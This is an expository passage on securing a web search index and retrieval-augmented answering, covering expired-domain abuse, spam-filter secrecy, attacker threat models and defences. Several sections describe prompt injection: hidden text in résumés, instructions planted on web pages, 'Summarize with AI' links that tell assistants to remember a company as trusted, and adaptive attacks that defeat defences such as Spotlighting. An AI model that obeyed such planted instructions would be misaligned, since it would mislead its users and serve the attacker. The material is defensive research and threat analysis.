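A domain's reputation belongs to a name, and the name can get a new holder. If the boot shop stops paying for its domain and a casino registers it, the casino inherits the links from hiking clubs, the topic label, and any place on a list of trusted sites. The usual technical checks also succeed:

- The domain name system directs visitors to the casino's server, because the casino now controls the records.
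- A certificate authority issues a valid certificate for encrypted connections, because the casino can prove that it controls the domain.
- Links on other sites still work, because they contain only the address.

Each check is correct. The certificate, for example, confirms that the visitor has reached the server of whoever controls the domain today, but it was not designed to show that this is the same business as last year.

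In the filter worked by hand, a page with three spam words scores 5.10 and the filter flags it. If the filter also treated an old, well-linked domain as evidence of honesty, with the same weight as the five honest words, a spammer could put the same page on such a domain without changing its text, and it would score −0.40 and pass. Buyers of expired domains can also poison datasets that list only addresses, because they control the content at those addresses.

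A thief can get the same benefits without waiting for the domain to expire by breaking into the owner's account at the registrar or at the company that hosts its DNS records. An owner can also lose control of part of a domain by mistake. Suppose the shop runs a sale page on a rented cloud service, then cancels the service but forgets to delete the DNS record that points to it. If the cloud provider lets another customer claim the abandoned name, that customer's pages will appear under the shop's domain.

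A new registration date, new servers or a sudden change of topic can be signs that a domain has a new holder, but none is reliable alone. A domain that changes hands at auction before the registry deletes it may keep its old registration date, and honest businesses also move servers and get sold. In 2024 Google added "expired domain abuse" to its spam policies to cover people who buy old domains mainly to rank low-value pages. The policy covers how the new holder uses the domain, so an honest buyer can still build a new site on it.

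Theft of a domain is a loss of possession, but expiry is not. Treating possession separately from confidentiality and integrity matters for a stolen domain, because the name was never secret and the search engine's stored data may be correct. It also shows who has to act, since the search engine can demote the pages but only the registrar can return the domain.

### Whether a filter should depend on secrecy

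Cryptographers have a rule, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many security engineers apply it to software in general, but search companies mostly don't apply it to their spam filters.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. On appeal, Google's head of search said that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*. She was concerned that a competitor might leak the spam scores of pages in Google's index and that spammers would learn from them. The Justice Department had argued that Google could share index data without undue risk of reverse engineering. Google had a commercial reason to resist sharing, but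 that doesn't make the concern wrong, because a list of pages with their spam scores is what someone needs to train a copy of the spam classifier.

Experiments also suggest that secrecy has some value. In Lowd and Meek's tests, spammers who got no feedback from the filter had to add almost four times as many words as those who could send test messages, but their messages still got through.

Kerckhoffs's rule is hard to apply to a filter because no part of a filter works quite like a key. A cipher's key is random, so knowing an old key doesn't help an attacker guess its replacement. But a retrained spam filter will resemble the old one, because spam and honest pages won't have changed much, and many pages that passed the old filter will pass the new one. The Chrome classifier, which the same method defeated seven years later, is an extreme case.

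A reasonable compromise is to test the filter as if the attacker had a copy, but still keep it secret. If the filter catches 95% of spam from ordinary spammers but only 10% from those who have a copy, the operator knows how much the filter depends on secrecy. The operator can also give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake even when everybody knows the filter uses it. Links from fifty independent hiking clubs take years to earn, for example, whereas a spammer can easily repeat an honest word. But a spammer can also buy those links along with an expired domain, so such evidence remains reliable after disclosure only if the operator notices when domains change hands.

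Secrecy can't protect the Open Web Index's tags, because its software and data are intentionally public. OpenWebSearch.eu does require users to register, and it releases the data for research and development under a research licence. But a spammer could still register, download the tags for competing pages and run the same software on a draft. Public access also lets outsiders find and report wrong tags, which they can't do for a private index.

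The Open Web Index is meant to be copied, so copying it isn't a loss of possession. The project needs to protect its control of the official version, which includes its domain, the accounts that can publish a release and any keys that sign it. If an attacker gained control of these, every search engine that downloaded the next update could receive altered tags from the official address.

A search engine built on the index can also keep its own spam filter private. If three engines each missed 5% of spam and their mistakes were independent, only about one spam page in 8,000 would get past all three. Their mistakes probably won't be independent if they all train on the same public data. Pages designed to evade one phishing detector often fooled another, so an engine also needs some private training examples to gain much from a private filter.

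## How to list what attackers want, know and can do

A spammer with a private copy of the filter can try thousands of drafts in an evening, while one without a copy has to publish a page and wait to see whether the filter catches it. A protection that stops one spammer may do nothing against the other. The operator therefore needs to describe each attacker precisely enough to test a protection against that description.

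### Goal, knowledge and capability

Researchers often describe attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, set out this scheme in detail:

- The goal states which property the attacker wants to damage (they use integrity, availability and privacy) and how selectively, from one chosen page to as many pages as possible.
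- Knowledge covers the training examples, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's weights, and any feedback the attacker can get from the classifier.
- Capability covers whether the attacker can affect training or only later inputs, how many examples they control, and which features they can change and by how much.

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker acts rationally, so a defender who has listed the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities can work out the best attack. In the spam filter worked by hand, a spammer who knows every weight and can add words, but can't delete the three that sell the product, will add five words typical of legitimate email. A spammer who knows only which words the filter counts would first have to find out which of them help the message get through.

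The defender then adds the predicted attack to the test data, because pages collected earlier don't show how spammers will respond to the filter.

Researchers often describe an attacker's knowledge too loosely for readers to compare results across papers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences. Some papers gave a "white-box" attacker the training data and others did not, and one paper's "grey-box" attacker knew about as much as another's "white-box" attacker. The review recommends stating what the attacker knows about every component of the system, not just the model.

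Facebook's spam defences check first for automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then check the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught them, so even a perfect copy of the content classifier wouldn't be enough to get spam through.

Under capability, the operator also needs to record which features of a page the attacker has to keep. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by this constraint. An attacker who streams a pirated boxing match has to preserve the match, but viewers will accept odd cropping. A spammer can write any page that still sells the product. An attacker who comments on a forum needs text that looks normal to its moderators, while text that only crawlers see can look like anything.

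*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes what job applicants who hide text in their résumés want, know and can do. They want a better result from automated screening without a human reader noticing the text. They know that employers use such systems but can't inspect or query them. They control everything in the file, including the colour, size and position of the text.

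### Budget and patience

Two attackers with the same goal, knowledge and capability may differ in how much they will spend and how long they will wait. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

An operator who measured effort only in queries would rank these attackers misleadingly. The team that won with 320 queries had two members and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, though that overstates its work because it waited to see how its rivals did. A person working alone needed 608 queries but finished in 12 days. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated its attack and may have spent little time on it.

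Attackers can sometimes spend money to save time. Suppose a spammer needs 320 tests, and the invented index shows the result of each one after a day. The tests take 320 days on one site, but only 10 days on 32 sites costing $10 each, provided that no test depends on the result of an earlier one.

An attacker who wants profit can't spend more on each page than it earns on average. If a spam page in the top five earns $15 a day and lasts 10 days before the operator removes it, one success is worth $150. If one page in 50 succeeds, the spammer can spend up to $3 per page without losing money. That is too little to pay a writer $30 a page, but more than enough for generated text.

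The table shows a full entry for the seller of the worthless boot spray. Each line is specific enough for somebody else to check.

| Element | Entry for the spray seller | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep a page in the top five for "waterproof leather boots" for a week | Look at the daily rankings |
| Knowledge | Has read the public documentation but not the filter's weights | Ask an outsider to find out more |
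| Capability | Can publish any page that still sells the spray | Try it without staff access |
| Budget | $500 and 40 hours of work | Compare it with likely profits and current prices |
| Patience | Three months | Compare it with earlier spam campaigns |

### A ladder of capabilities

Most attacks on a web index need at least one of eight capabilities. They appear here roughly in order of difficulty:

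1. Publish a page. Anybody can do this, and an attacker with their own server also controls the technical headers and which version each visitor gets.
2. Comment on a trusted site. The attacker needs an account and has to get past the moderators, but the comment benefits from the site's existing rank.
3. Generate clicks or reports. The attacker needs enough accounts or network addresses to look like many people.
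4. Query the system at scale. The attacker has to get around limits on automated queries.
5. Buy a domain. An old one may come with links, a topic label and a good reputation.
6. Influence labels. The attacker becomes a directory editor or a paid labeller, or bribes one.
7. Alter a supplied dataset or model. The attacker breaks into the supplier or persuades the operator to use a doctored version.
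8. Act as an insider. Employees can already do this, and so can an intruder with an employee's password.

The order of difficulty varies between pipelines. In the Open Web Index, where users can push annotations to the server, influencing labels may be easier than buying a well-known domain. One capability can also replace another. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers who buy expired domains can change what a published dataset contains without breaking into its supplier.

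The next table applies the ladder to the attacks from earlier sections. It lists the main property each attack damages and the lowest capability an attacker needs to attempt it.

| Stage | Vector | Property damaged | Lowest capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Endless links occupy the crawler | Availability | Publish a page |
| Discovery | False take-down requests remove an honest page | Availability | Generate reports |
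| Fetching | The server shows the crawler a different page | Authenticity | Publish a page |
| Tagging | A page's wording earns a false tag | Integrity | Publish a page |
| Tagging | Unusual text slows a language-model tagger | Availability | Publish a page |
| Tagging | An old domain keeps its topic label | Integrity | Buy a domain |
| Training | False reports become training labels | Integrity | Generate reports |
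| Training | A bribed worker labels spam as honest | Integrity | Influence labels |
| Training | An expired domain serves new images to dataset users | Integrity | Buy a domain |
| Training | A downloaded model contains a backdoor | Integrity | Alter a supplied model |
| Indexing | A false page fills a gap in coverage | Integrity | Publish a page |
| Ranking | Automated clicks pass for readers' choices | Authenticity | Generate clicks |
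| Ranking | Spam links get a rival demoted | Availability | Publish a page |
| Answering | A forum comment promotes an invented product | Integrity | Comment on a trusted site |
| Answering | A planted document triggers a refusal | Availability | Publish a page |
| Answering | Recorded answers train a copy of the model | Possession | Query the system at scale |
| Storage | Someone copies the stored embeddings | Possession | Act as an insider |
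| Release | A captured account publishes altered tags | Possession | Act as an insider |

An attacker needs only a published page to attempt seven of the 18 vectors, but succeeding is harder. For example, a false page about a popular subject would probably also need an old domain or many links before anyone saw it. The count of seven depends on how finely the analyst divides the vectors, so it isn't an estimate of how many attacks to expect.

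### Aids for finding missing entries

A team that lists vectors from memory will forget some, and several published aids can help. With Microsoft's STRIDE, a team checks each trust boundary for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For take-down requests, the team asks under "spoofing" who really sent the request, and under "repudiation" whether the sender could later deny it. But a team that reads the six terms in their usual sense could miss a page that gets a false tag, because the page doesn't tamper with anything the operator stores. It could also miss bulk copying of public results, because that discloses no secret.

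Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI applies the same categories to a machine-learning system's assets, including its labels and trained models. It should prompt a team to ask who can change a label. It is less likely to draw attention to links or domains, which affect a search engine's decisions but are not part of its machine learning.

Microsoft also published security-review questions for AI systems in 2019, including how a team would know if somebody had tampered with its data and whether it trains on input from users. These are good questions to ask about clicks and reports. However, they date from before retrieval-augmented generation became common, so a team could answer them well and still overlook the risk that a language model retrieves a false page and bases its answer on it.

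MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques of attackers against AI systems. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider it better suited to daily security work than general guidelines are. It also gives teams common names for attacks. When Microsoft (2026) found companies planting instructions for AI assistants, it classified the practice under the ATLAS entries for prompt injection and memory poisoning. But ATLAS focuses on attacks against AI, so a team that uses only ATLAS may overlook older search spam, such as links bought to harm a rival.

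OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of common risks to machine-learning systems and language-model applications. The lists are short enough to review in one meeting. The language-model list includes weaknesses in embeddings and excessive use of computing power. Because the lists cover applications of every kind, they offer little help with ranking, where an attacker can succeed by moving an honest page from third place to 300th.

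FRAME requires the most work. A system owner fills in a questionnaire for one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and scores each answer from 0 to 1. The software then ranks the risks. Repeating it for each type of attacker helps a team notice how much attackers' abilities differ, but FRAME can't assess an attacker the team never selects. It covers only damage to privacy, integrity and availability, so authenticity and possession need separate entries. Shapira and colleagues take FRAME's success rates from published experiments. These rates may be too high for a search engine, since many experiments put the planted document straight into the collection.

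Databases of past incidents provide examples but don't show how often incidents occur. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Details such as the attacker's intent are optional, and most reports lack them. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, listed only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports.

It makes sense to go through the pipeline stage by stage first, then apply STRIDE at each trust boundary and use ATLAS or an OWASP list to look for attacks on models that the team has missed. The team itself would still have to add lost rank and bulk copying.

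### What real attackers do

Real attackers seem to prefer simple tricks to the careful calculation often used in published attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 4,600 screenshots of phishing pages that a commercial detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022, and found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. Of these, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping. None clearly required calculation against the model, though a screenshot can't prove how somebody made a page. The sample also leaves out phishing pages that the detector confidently classified as legitimate, which would include the most successful attacks.

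The head of AI at the security firm Sophos attributes this preference to cost. He thinks the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than calculating a change that fools a model.

Surveys of practitioners measure defenders' concerns, not attackers' behaviour. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five studies from 2020 to 2022. In one, 28 companies worried mainly about poisoning, and in another, many developers said they had never thought about securing their models. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. The survey had only 12 respondents, so this is weak evidence, but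 it suggests that a team of machine-learning engineers should invite a security specialist to help with the list.

Ordinary businesses also carry out attacks. Some put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their sites that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 of these prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, in web addresses sent by email. Free tools made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft didn't measure how often they worked. The instruction reaches the assistant through a visitor's click instead of a crawled page, so these figures are better evidence of who is willing to manipulate AI systems than of what a crawler will find.

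The résumé study measured how many people tried an attack on one kind of system. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector on 196,682 résumés and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained no instruction, only extra skills, experience or keywords. The researchers estimate that about 14% of the flags, some 280 résumés, are false alarms, so their description of 1% as a conservative lower bound is too strong. They also checked 100 résumés that their detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample that small could easily miss hidden text present in 1% or 2% of the passed résumés.

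Planted instructions are much rarer on the web as a whole. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. At that rate, the invented index would add eight such pages a day. Instructions were nearly 90 times as common in the résumés, perhaps because applicants can expect a screening program to read their files and stand to gain a job. The phrase search would have missed hidden keywords, the main technique in the résumés.

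Khodayari and colleagues also recorded who had planted the text. Site operators accounted for 80.6% of the instructions, people who supplied content such as job advertisements for 17.6%, and users who wrote comments for 1.8%. When the researchers added results from two other search services, the total rose to 15,387 instructions. Most were meant to disrupt AI systems, protect content or identify bots, and about 10% were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Fifty-four templates covered 95% of the instructions, so most people had probably copied or slightly adapted existing text. In tests with 13 models, the instructions worked at most 8% of the time.

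This evidence suggests that the invented index would face many attackers who control a page, copy a known trick and accept a low success rate. If AI agents make skilled work easier to obtain, more attackers may be able to design their own attacks.

### The argument for listing capabilities first

An operator could buy a well-reviewed filter and write the threat model afterwards. The argument against this order has five premises:

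1. A protection works only against attackers with certain capabilities.
2. If the real attackers have other capabilities, the protection may achieve very little.
3. The operator can't afford every protection.
4. The operator can find out most of the relevant capabilities before choosing a protection.
5. People who have already chosen a protection tend to describe the attacker it stops.

If these are true, the operator should list capabilities first.

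The résumé study supports the first two premises. Zhang and colleagues tested three prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector caught five of the 100 and another caught seven. Both were designed to find explicit instructions, which most of these applicants didn't use. The third caught 87 but also flagged almost every honest résumé. An employer who had written down that applicants can hide any text, including ordinary keywords, would have had good reason to test detectors on such text before buying one.

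The third premise limits the argument to protections that cost a lot or harm honest pages. An operator doesn't need a list of attackers to justify backups and software updates. Even for expensive protections, listing every possible attack would be wasteful. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend estimating how likely an attack is from its cost and benefit to the attacker, then comparing the expected damage with the cost of a countermeasure.

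For the fourth premise to hold, the operator only has to list what outsiders can do, without knowing who they are or why they would do it. This premise is the easiest to doubt, because a list can't include attackers nobody has thought of, but it can still include what those attackers could do. About half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in technical headers, which browsers don't display. A list of every field the pipeline reads would have included these headers, which a team picturing a spammer writing a web page might have missed.

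This doesn't help with flaws the operator doesn't know about, such as the missing ownership check in Open WebUI. The operator therefore also has to watch for harm that no entry explains, such as honest pages disappearing from results.

Attackers also change their methods, so a list goes out of date. In one of the résumé collections, the share of résumés with hidden text rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% that year, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which self-promoting text helped when few applicants used it and stopped working when many did. The spread of a successful attack can therefore push attackers towards new methods.

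Attackers' capabilities usually change more slowly than their methods. Job applicants were already hiding keywords in their résumés in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. They had the same control over their files after the screening system changed. Biggio and colleagues argue that anticipating attacks gives the defender more time because each new attack then takes more effort to develop. The operator still has to revise the list, especially the entries for budget and knowledge, which can change within months.

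Even a list written before choosing a protection may suit one that somebody already has in mind. Gilmer and colleagues found this problem in more than 50 papers on defending image classifiers. Nearly all of the papers assumed that the attacker starts with a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. This assumption makes results easy to compare, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small to see. Many papers use the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, although a real attacker could knock the sign over instead.

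This criticism supports the fifth premise, but it also shows that the order of work isn't enough to prevent a biased list. A team that hopes to buy an injection filter can still list only injected instructions. To prevent this, the operator can ask somebody with no stake in the purchase to look for a cheaper way to reach each goal, and require a written reason for every capability left out. If nobody can explain why the spray seller couldn't buy an old domain, that capability belongs on the list, even if the team's preferred filter can't defend against it.

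## How to choose protections from that list

A protection is worth adding if it removes a capability that an attacker on the operator's list has, or makes that capability harder to use. The operator should judge the protection against an attacker who knows about it. For example, if the operator removes hidden text, the seller of the worthless boot spray can move the same words into a visible footer.

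According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a protection can make an attack require more resources, such as time, or make failure worse for the attacker, for instance by getting them caught. They point out that protections also require computing power, maintenance and regular testing from the defender. A search engine also has to consider honest publishers, who may lose visitors because of a protection aimed at attackers.

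### Testing with attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a new defence on attacks that already exist. An attacker who knows the defence can design a new attack to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences for language models, most of them meant to stop prompt injection. They had four kinds of attack:

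- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which words to change.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write better attacks, using the scores of its earlier attempts.
- Search attacks keep the most successful texts, ask a language model for variations and repeat.
- Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they expected to work best. Against most of the 12 defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of the 12. The table shows five of the defences.

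| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers separate trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The model trains on examples of injected instructions | 96% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for injected instructions | 71% |
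| MELON | The model runs twice, once without the user's request, and a program compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Old attacks from a standard test set succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. A published success rate near zero may therefore be accurate and still be little help in predicting how often an attacker who studies the defence will succeed.

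The adaptive figures are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the search attacks on detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a spammer on the open web usually can't. But human attackers broke every defence they tried, even with limited information. In one set of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This doesn't mean that a typical person would succeed in all of them.

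An operator needs both kinds of figure. Most people who plant instructions on web pages copy a known template, so the success rate of old attacks is a fair guide to how a defence will do against them. For a skilled attacker with a reason to target this index, the operator should hire testers, explain the defence to them and give them the budget and time listed for that attacker. If the testers fail, the defence may still be weak, because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test cannot prove that a defence works.

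### Separating page text from instructions

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching make it harder for someone who can publish a page to get a model to follow instructions in it. They do almost no harm to honest publishers, because they don't reject any pages, but they fail against adaptive attacks.

Detectors that reject suspicious pages harm publishers more, because a security blog that quotes an injected instruction could disappear from the index. Many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like ordinary business messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag far more harmless text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking simple attacks.

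Limiting what the model can do if an attack succeeds is safer. For example, a search engine can give a topic tagger one page at a time and accept only fixed labels. This takes more computing than processing pages in batches, but honest publishers lose nothing. The approach is much less useful for a model that writes answers for readers, because its output has to be free text.

### Protecting the training data

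Recorded hashes stop an attacker from changing an old dataset by buying an expired domain. They also exclude pictures that honest sites have resized since the list came out. For its own spam filter, the operator of the invented index can avoid this loss by saving each page when a reviewer labels it. At 100 kilobytes a page, the 50,000 training pages would take only 5 gigabytes. Neither method helps if the page was already poisoned when the operator hashed or saved it.

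Delayed snapshots protect against attackers who time an edit to land just before somebody copies the data, but they also delay honest corrections. A day's delay hardly matters for a training set. It would be a serious problem for a search index, because people searching for news want today's pages. Delays also don't help against false statements that nobody notices.

Limiting the weight of any one source helps against attackers who can publish many pages. In the hand-worked filter example, a spammer who could only add pages to the training set needed about 2,300 of them to get a page with three spam words accepted. If the operator uses at most 20 training pages from any one domain, the spammer needs 115 domains, which cost $1,150 at $10 each. The spray seller, with $500, could buy 50 domains and add 1,000 pages. That would lower the page's score from 5.10 to about 1.80, still above the rejection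 threshold of 0.

This limit is unfair to platforms that host many independent authors. A blogging service with 10,000 honest writers would count as one domain and contribute 20 pages, so the filter would learn little about their writing. The operator could treat each blog as a separate source, but then a spammer could open 115 free blogs. The limit also fails against anyone who can afford enough domains or post on other people's sites.

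Robust training means training a model so that bad examples or altered inputs affect it less. One method divides the 50,000 training pages into 50 parts, trains a separate filter on each and takes a majority vote. A planted page affects only the filter trained on its part. If 35 filters classify a page as spam and 15 classify it as honest, the attacker must change at least ten votes to force a tie, so nine planted pages can't change the result, whatever they contain.

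The guarantee is small, since an attacker who can plant a few hundred pages could still win the vote. Providing it also lowers accuracy, because each filter learns from only 1,000 pages, of which about 20 are spam. Unusual legitimate pages, such as those in a small language, might be missing from most of the parts, and the filters could then misjudge them.

Adversarial training is a different kind of robust training, in which the model learns from examples of attacks. It can fail against adaptive attacks, 96% of which succeeded against MetaSecAlign, compared with only 2% of the attacks in a standard test set. According to Nasr and colleagues, earlier work on images found meaningful robustness only when training generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack included. A search engine that retrains on last month's spam will catch more copies of it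 but can't be relied on to catch new kinds.

### Answering from each page separately

A retrieval-augmented system normally gives the model all the retrieved pages at once, so one planted page can affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking the model the question separately for each page or small group of pages and then combining the answers, so that each planted page can corrupt only one of them.

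For a multiple-choice question, the system can take a majority vote across the pages it retrieves. Suppose it retrieves ten pages about whether a boot is waterproof. Four support the right answer, three support neither answer, and three were planted to support the false one, so the right answer wins by 4 votes to 3. A fourth planted page would tie the vote if it replaced a neutral page, or make the false answer win by 4 to 3 if it replaced a page supporting the right answer.

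The right answer is certain to win if its lead among the honest pages is greater than the number of planted pages. In the example, all four honest votes go to the right answer, so its lead is 4, which is enough against three planted pages but not against four. The rule doesn't depend on what the planted pages contain, so an attacker who knows exactly how the system works can't get around it by writing a cleverer page.

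Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings with the same meaning. In one of Xiang and colleagues' methods, a program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages. When all ten pages produced an answer in the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least two answers, so a single planted page couldn't introduce a new word. But if five or fewer pages produced an answer, one appearance was enough, so the method gives less protection on subjects that few pages cover.

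The other method combines the answers as the model writes. For each possible next word, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns it when reading each page separately. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted page can add at most 1 to any word's total.

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each question-answering dataset and retrieved ten pages per question through Google. Even with one planted page, they could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. The system could still answer the other questions correctly, but without a guarantee. When they tried two known attacks on short-answer questions, at most 15% succeeded.

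The introduction to the study says that the method reduced attack success from over 90% to about 10%. That overstates the improvement in many of the tests, because for the two open models, attacks on the unprotected system succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time, depending on the attack and the dataset.

The method took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as normal retrieval-augmented generation. It also made long answers worse, even without an attack. On short biographies, one model's quality score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 with the keyword method. Questions that need facts from several pages are also difficult, because no page contains the whole answer. The method gave no guarantee when five of the ten pages were planted. Xiang and colleagues leave the retrieval stage unprotected, so the operator still needs another way to keep planted pages out of the top ten.

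Voting can hurt honest publishers who are right before anyone else. If a laboratory discovers that a popular boot leaks, nine older pages that call the boot waterproof will outvote the laboratory's page. The system could reduce this harm by showing the minority answer and its source.

Voting may also help against documents that make a model refuse to answer, because a refusal should count as only one page with no answer. Xiang and colleagues tested false answers rather than refusals, so this still needs an experiment.

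Recent work on intrusion detection also suggests that extra sources help against prompt injection. Apurba and colleagues found that an injected instruction changed the classifier's label 35–55% of the time with one retrieved document in the input, but only 0.6–2.4% of the time with several. However, their classifier was inaccurate even without attacks, and some attacks on web answers worked better when the system retrieved more documents. Retrieving more pages is therefore less dependable than limiting each page's influence.

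Votes also need to come from independent sources. If the operator knows that the three planted pages about the boot have the same owner, it can count them as one vote, and the right answer wins 4 to 1. The spammer can respond by registering each site under a different name.

### Spam policies and their side effects

Search operators also publish rules and penalise sites that break them. Google uses automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers to find violations of its spam policies. Sites it catches may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google's definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search.

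Google added this wording on 15 May 2026 and called it a clarification, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that the change followed a BBC investigation that found misleading pages could influence answers from Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots.

A policy increases the penalty for getting caught, but it doesn't remove any technical capability, so a false page can still reach a language model until somebody catches it. The penalty should matter to an established business, such as one of the companies that planted instructions in visitors' AI assistants, because it could lose its ordinary search traffic. It matters much less to a spammer who paid $10 for a domain and plans to abandon it the next week.

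A dispute in Europe shows how such a rule can hurt publishers who don't see themselves as spammers. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. A casino advertiser can exploit this by paying a medical site to host a page, which then ranks higher than it would have on the advertiser's own site. Google's site reputation policy prohibits this, and until August 2026 Google enforced it worldwide with manual actions, which are penalties imposed after human review.

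Publishers complained that the policy also hit sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, which are ordinary sources of income for news organisations, according to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. The European Commission opened an investigation. A Commission spokesman said the policy had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that European users are just as frustrated by these tactics and that the company stands by its policy.

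These penalties stopped affecting results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) on 30 August 2026. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.

By the choice rule, separation is the better protection. It removes the advertiser's capability to borrow a trusted site's reputation. It doesn't penalise the page itself, so an honest affiliate section can keep whatever rank it earns. However, Google says a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, so a short campaign could make its money before those signals are gone.

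The change also lets researchers compare the two approaches. Austria is in the European Economic Area and Switzerland isn't, so a researcher could send the same German queries from Vienna and Zurich and count the rented casino pages in each set of results. Local ranking differences would make the comparison imperfect, but it would be better evidence than either side's statements.

### Human review and appeals

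Human review is most useful against attackers who send false reports. Google stated in its April 2026 documentation changes that it may now use spam reports to take manual action against a site. It also uses reports to improve its automated detection. Both uses make the report form more useful to a dishonest rival, so the operator needs someone to check the reported page before any penalty takes effect.

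Appeals help repair wrong decisions. Sites can ask Google to reconsider a manual action, and after that eligible sites can take a dispute over the site reputation policy to mediation. Sites that lose rank through automated systems may wait much longer, since Google says improvement after a spam update may depend on its systems learning over months. For a shop that makes most of its sales in one season, a successful appeal could come too late.

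An attacker can also overwhelm the reviewers who handle appeals. The invented index wrongly flags 9,800 honest pages a day. If the owners of 5% of them appeal and each appeal takes five minutes, the operator needs about five full-time reviewers. If spammers also appealed for all 19,000 of their flagged pages, the operator would need nearly 200 more. Limiting appeals per owner would reduce this load, but a large honest site with many flagged pages would then have to wait to appeal them all.

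The operator shouldn't feed successful appeals directly into training either. In the hand-worked filter, changing about 160 labels was enough to get the spam accepted, and a spammer might get that many changed by appealing until tired reviewers gave in. A second reviewer could check a sample of the new labels before they reach the training set.

### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring can make a successful attack less profitable, even though it doesn't stop an attacker from getting a page into the results. In the earlier example, a successful spam page earned $15 a day for 10 days, and one page in 50 succeeded. The spammer could therefore spend up to $3 on each page. If the operator removes successful pages after two days, each earns $30 and the limit falls to 60 cents. A spammer who pays $1 to generate and host a page would then lose money.

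Faster removal leaves less time to check whether a page is spam, so the operator will remove more legitimate pages by mistake. The operator can limit the harm by acting quickly only on queries where spam is profitable and by restoring pages just as quickly after an appeal.

Rollback means returning to an earlier copy of a model, an index or a set of tags. It limits how long the damage from poisoned labels or a captured account lasts, if the operator has a copy from before the attack. But it also undoes legitimate changes. If the operator restores last week's tags, a shop whose wrong tag was corrected since then will get the wrong tag back.

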